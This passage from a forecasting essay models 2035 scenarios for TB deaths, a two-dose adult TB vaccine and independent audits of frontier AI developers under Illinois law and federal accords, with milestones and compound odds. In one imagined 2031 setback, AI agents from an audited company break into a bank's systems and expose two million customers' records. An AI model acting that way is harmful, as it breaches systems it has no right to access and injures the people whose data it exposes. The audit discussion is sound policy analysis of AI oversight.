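The main analysis comes after 110 cases of TB. Under the test set out in *Design and feasibility considerations for a phase 3 efficacy trial*, the vaccine passes if the lower end of the uncertainty range for its protection is above 10%. With groups of equal size, it would just pass if 41 of the 110 cases were among vaccinated people, which would mean protection of about 41%. The main test covers only people who already carry the bacterium and don't have HIV. People who don't carry the bacterium rarely develop TB during a trial, so proving that the vaccine protects them would take about 134,800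 participants.

If the vaccine works, health systems will still have to get two doses to hundreds of millions of adults, most of whom rarely visit a clinic for a vaccination. The Serum Institute of India will make one component and the drug company GSK will supply the other, so a shortage of either would stop production. The Indian Express' *Gates MRI, SII tie-up for manufacture TB vaccine candidate* reports that the Serum Institute expects to invest more than $100 million before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. South Africa's health department is already preparing to register and introduce the vaccine, according to allAfrica's *South Africa Prepares for Potential New Adult TB Vaccine*.

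In the scenario, health workers vaccinate 300 million people between 2031 and 2034. At an invented price of $3 a dose plus $2 to deliver it, this costs $3 billion, or $750 million a year. The people vaccinated would be about 8% of those aged 15 or over in the 30 countries with the most TB. If programmes choose people at about two and a half times the average risk, such as prisoners, undernourished adults and people who live with a patient, the group would account for about 20% of deaths. With 50% protection, deaths in 2035 would be about 10% lower.

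### Who pays

Governments of low- and middle-income countries raised their own spending on TB by 14% in 2025, to $5.6 billion, while foreign aid fell by a similar percentage. Because aid is now the much smaller share, total spending still rose from $6 billion to $6.6 billion, according to allAfrica's *Tuberculose* (2026). WHO's target is $22 billion a year by 2027.

The aid cuts may still have done harm despite the increase. Some badly affected countries had less money overall in 2025, and WHO expects any harm may appear only after a delay. Tereza Kasaeva, who runs its TB department, warned that long-term cuts could cause up to 2 million additional deaths between 2025 and 2035. If those deaths were spread evenly, there would be nearly 200,000 more a year, and the default path would end with more than 900,000 deaths in 2035, only about 47% below 2015.

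In the optimistic version, total spending reaches $11 billion in 2033, half of WHO's target. This requires growth of about 6.6% a year, which is slower than in 2025 but has to continue for eight years.

### Three versions of 2035

For ordinary TB care, the optimistic version assumes that the whole world matches the pace of WHO's African Region from 2025. Deaths there fell by 46% between 2015 and 2024, or about 6.6% a year, according to WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025). At that rate, about 570,000 people worldwide would die of TB in 2035, and the vaccine would reduce that to about 513,000.

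| Version | Deaths in 2035 | Fall since 2015 | Yearly fall from 2025 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 734,000 | 58% | 4.2% | Progress continues at the pace of the past ten years |
| Grounded optimistic | 513,000 | 71% | 7.6% | Every region matches Africa's recent pace, and 300 million people get a vaccine that works |
| WHO target | 87,000 | 95% | 22.6% | A far better vaccine reaches nearly everyone at risk |

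Most of the gap between the trend and the optimistic scenario depends on money and clinics. Faster ordinary care accounts for about 164,000 of the 221,000 deaths avoided in 2035, and the vaccine for the other 57,000. If the vaccine trial fails, deaths could still fall by 67%. The vaccine should matter much more later. Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, expects new TB vaccines to help save 7.3 million lives by 2050 (*New "blockbuster" tuberculosis vaccines could save seven million lives by 2050*, 2026).

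The weakest part of this version is its assumption that TB deaths in India will fall as fast as they did in Africa. Many African TB patients also have HIV, and wider HIV treatment has prevented many of their deaths. India has relatively few such patients, and its TB deaths fell by only about 4.7% a year over the past decade. To match Africa's pace, India would have to reduce deaths faster than it has so far, and by means other than HIV treatment.

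Closing the gap between the optimistic version and the target would take a vaccine with about 85% protection and complete coverage. At 50% protection, fully vaccinating everyone at risk by 2035 would only reduce the 570,000 deaths to 285,000, more than three times the target of 87,000. No candidate vaccine has shown 85% protection in a large trial, so an author can't assume it by 2035 and still call the scenario grounded.

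### Audits that exist, and what they check

The closest thing to a working early version of the safeguard is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. From January 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws, but neither requires an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

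The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, including whether it follows its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. The auditor must have expertise in AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, though the company chooses and pays the auditor. Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is 0.6% of yearly revenue.

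Law firms also describe the publication requirement differently. Levi and colleagues write that companies must publish a redacted copy of the audit report with a summary, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a "high-level summary". With only a summary, outsiders would struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

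The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). But the Trump administration opposes such state laws, and the CCIA, a technology trade group, argued that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet. The CCIA's objection may be self-interested, but it is reasonable because few people outside the AI companies have tested the most advanced models in depth.

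Companies have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match this. Such evaluators could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year, but a company can revoke their access.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the text allows for these measures to become law later.

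On the default path, a few states require audits like those in Illinois and everything else stays voluntary. In the optimistic version, Congress passes a law, and by 2035 every company above the Illinois thresholds that sells AI in the United States has a yearly audit. The auditors run their own tests, and a serious failure delays a model's release until the company fixes it. An aspirational version would give auditors the same power in every country, including China, but the scenario leaves it out because China's government has no clear reason to admit them by 2035.

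### Milestones

For 300 million people to be vaccinated by the end of 2034, vaccination has to start in 2031, so regulators must approve the vaccine in 2030 and the trial must succeed by early 2029. The audit timeline has more slack, but auditors need several years of practice before anyone will trust them to delay a release. In the table, "granted" marks assumptions the scenario takes as given.

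| Date | Event | Who acts, and why | Observable sign | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | The vaccine passes its trial | Nobody can choose this result | Protection above 10% at the lower end of the range | Favourable fact |
| End of 2028 | The first Illinois audits are under way | Developers want to avoid fines and bad publicity | At least four large developers have named an auditor | Default path |
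| 2030 | India, Indonesia and South Africa approve the vaccine | Regulators have strong trial data, and two of the countries expect to share in production | Published approvals | Likely if the trial succeeds |
| 2030 | Congress passes a federal audit law that replaces the state ones | Companies want one set of rules, and members want to show results before the November elections | A signed law | Granted |
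| 2033 | TB spending reaches $11 billion, and 180 million people have been vaccinated | India's government wants a visible success before the 2034 election, and donors match new domestic money | WHO's yearly report | Granted |
| 2033 | Auditors begin running their own tests on models | Congress responds to business customers and insurers | The first published test results | Granted |
| 2035 | TB deaths fall to about 513,000 | Health ministries keep paying for tests, medicines and vaccines | WHO's report in late 2036 | Outcome |
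| 2035 | A failed test delays the release of a model | An auditor uses its legal power | A public notice of the delay | Outcome |

The federal law makes audits compulsory, and companies accept this because the law also replaces state rules that differ from one another. Illinois loses the power to set stricter rules, so some safety groups oppose the law. The scenario includes their defeat to be realistic.

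The setback comes in 2031, when agents built by an audited company break into a bank's systems and expose the records of two million customers. The audit report, published four months earlier, was accurate. The company had followed its framework, but the framework didn't cover large groups of agents working together.

At first this makes stronger audits less likely. The companies' trade group argues that audits are expensive and catch nothing, and a bill to let auditors test models themselves fails in the Senate. Insurers then stop covering break-ins by AI agents that no outsider has tested. Banks and hospitals can't use uninsured agents, so they lobby for the bill, and it passes in late 2032.

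Congress also has a method ready to adopt. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In the scenario, officials spend the following years improving their tests under that scheme. The companies also win a concession that lets them release a model if the auditor doesn't finish within 60 days.

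### The odds

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps in the same part have happened.

| Step | Odds | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine passes its trial | 65% | The earlier trial was promising but small |
| Regulators approve it by the end of 2030 | 85% | Applications start in 2029, and some countries are already preparing |
| Health workers vaccinate 300 million people by the end of 2034 | 30% | Few countries have vaccinated so many adults outside a pandemic |
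| Other TB care matches Africa's pace | 40% | A world that pays for the vaccine would probably pay for clinics too |
| **Whole TB story** | **7%** | |
| Illinois audits start on time | 60% | The law has broad support in the state, but the federal government may block it |
| Congress passes an audit law by the end of 2030 | 35% | Companies want uniform rules, but Congress often fails to agree on any |
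| Auditors can test models themselves by 2033 | 50% | Customers and insurers have a motive, and companies have secrets to protect |
| A failed test delays a release by the end of 2035 | 80% | Serious faults are common, but auditors may hesitate to act |
| **Whole audit story** | **8%** | |

The odds for the trial come from the 110-case rule. If the vaccine's true protection is 50%, there is about an 84% chance that 41 or fewer of the 110 cases will be among vaccinated people, compared with about 52% if the true protection is 40%. Small trials with striking results often overstate the effect, so the scenario weights the two possibilities equally and subtracts a few percentage points for possible safety problems.

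If the two stories were independent, the chance of both coming true would be about 0.6%. They probably share a cause, because an American government that restores health aid may also be more willing to regulate AI companies. If the TB story coming true raised the chance of the audit story from 8% to 12%, the chance of both would be about 0.8%. Multiplying by the 50% chance that AI develops as described gives about 0.4%.

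That number is tiny, but either story can happen without the other. Given the description of AI, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 14%. A funder who cares about TB should look at the 7% chance of the TB story, or at the odds of the one step she can influence. Deaths could also fall by 71% without a vaccine if ordinary care improved by 7.6% a year, so the chance of reaching that figure by any route is somewhat higher and might be about 10%.

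### Signs of failure by the end of 2028

The number of deaths won't be a good early sign. WHO's report in late 2028 will cover 2027, when deaths would be about 1.04 million on the default path and 985,000 on the optimistic one. The gap of roughly 50,000 is about as large as WHO's latest revision of a single year's estimate. These signs would be more informative:

- The vaccine trial stops early because the vaccine isn't working, or reports more than 41 of its 110 cases among vaccinated people.
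- Health services still diagnose and report only 79% of people who fall ill, a share that has hardly changed since 2023.
- Total spending on TB is below the $6.6 billion of 2025.
- No government or international fund has set aside money to buy the vaccine.
- A court or Congress blocks the Illinois law and nothing replaces it.
- Fewer than four large developers have hired an auditor, or the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have left without publishing anything.

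A late trial result would not belong on this list. The analysis can't begin until there have been 110 cases across both groups, and an effective vaccine would slow that count, so a delay could be good news. The number of AI X-ray machines in use is also uninformative because it will rise on the default path.

If the vaccine fails, the author should remove it and lower the target to a 67% fall, since the case for faster diagnosis and treatment would still hold. If spending falls, she should lower the odds of both the vaccine roll-out and the faster pace of care, because both depend on the same budgets. If Congress blocks the Illinois law, she would need a new first step for the audit story, perhaps a large government buyer's contract that rules out any model an outside auditor hasn't tested.
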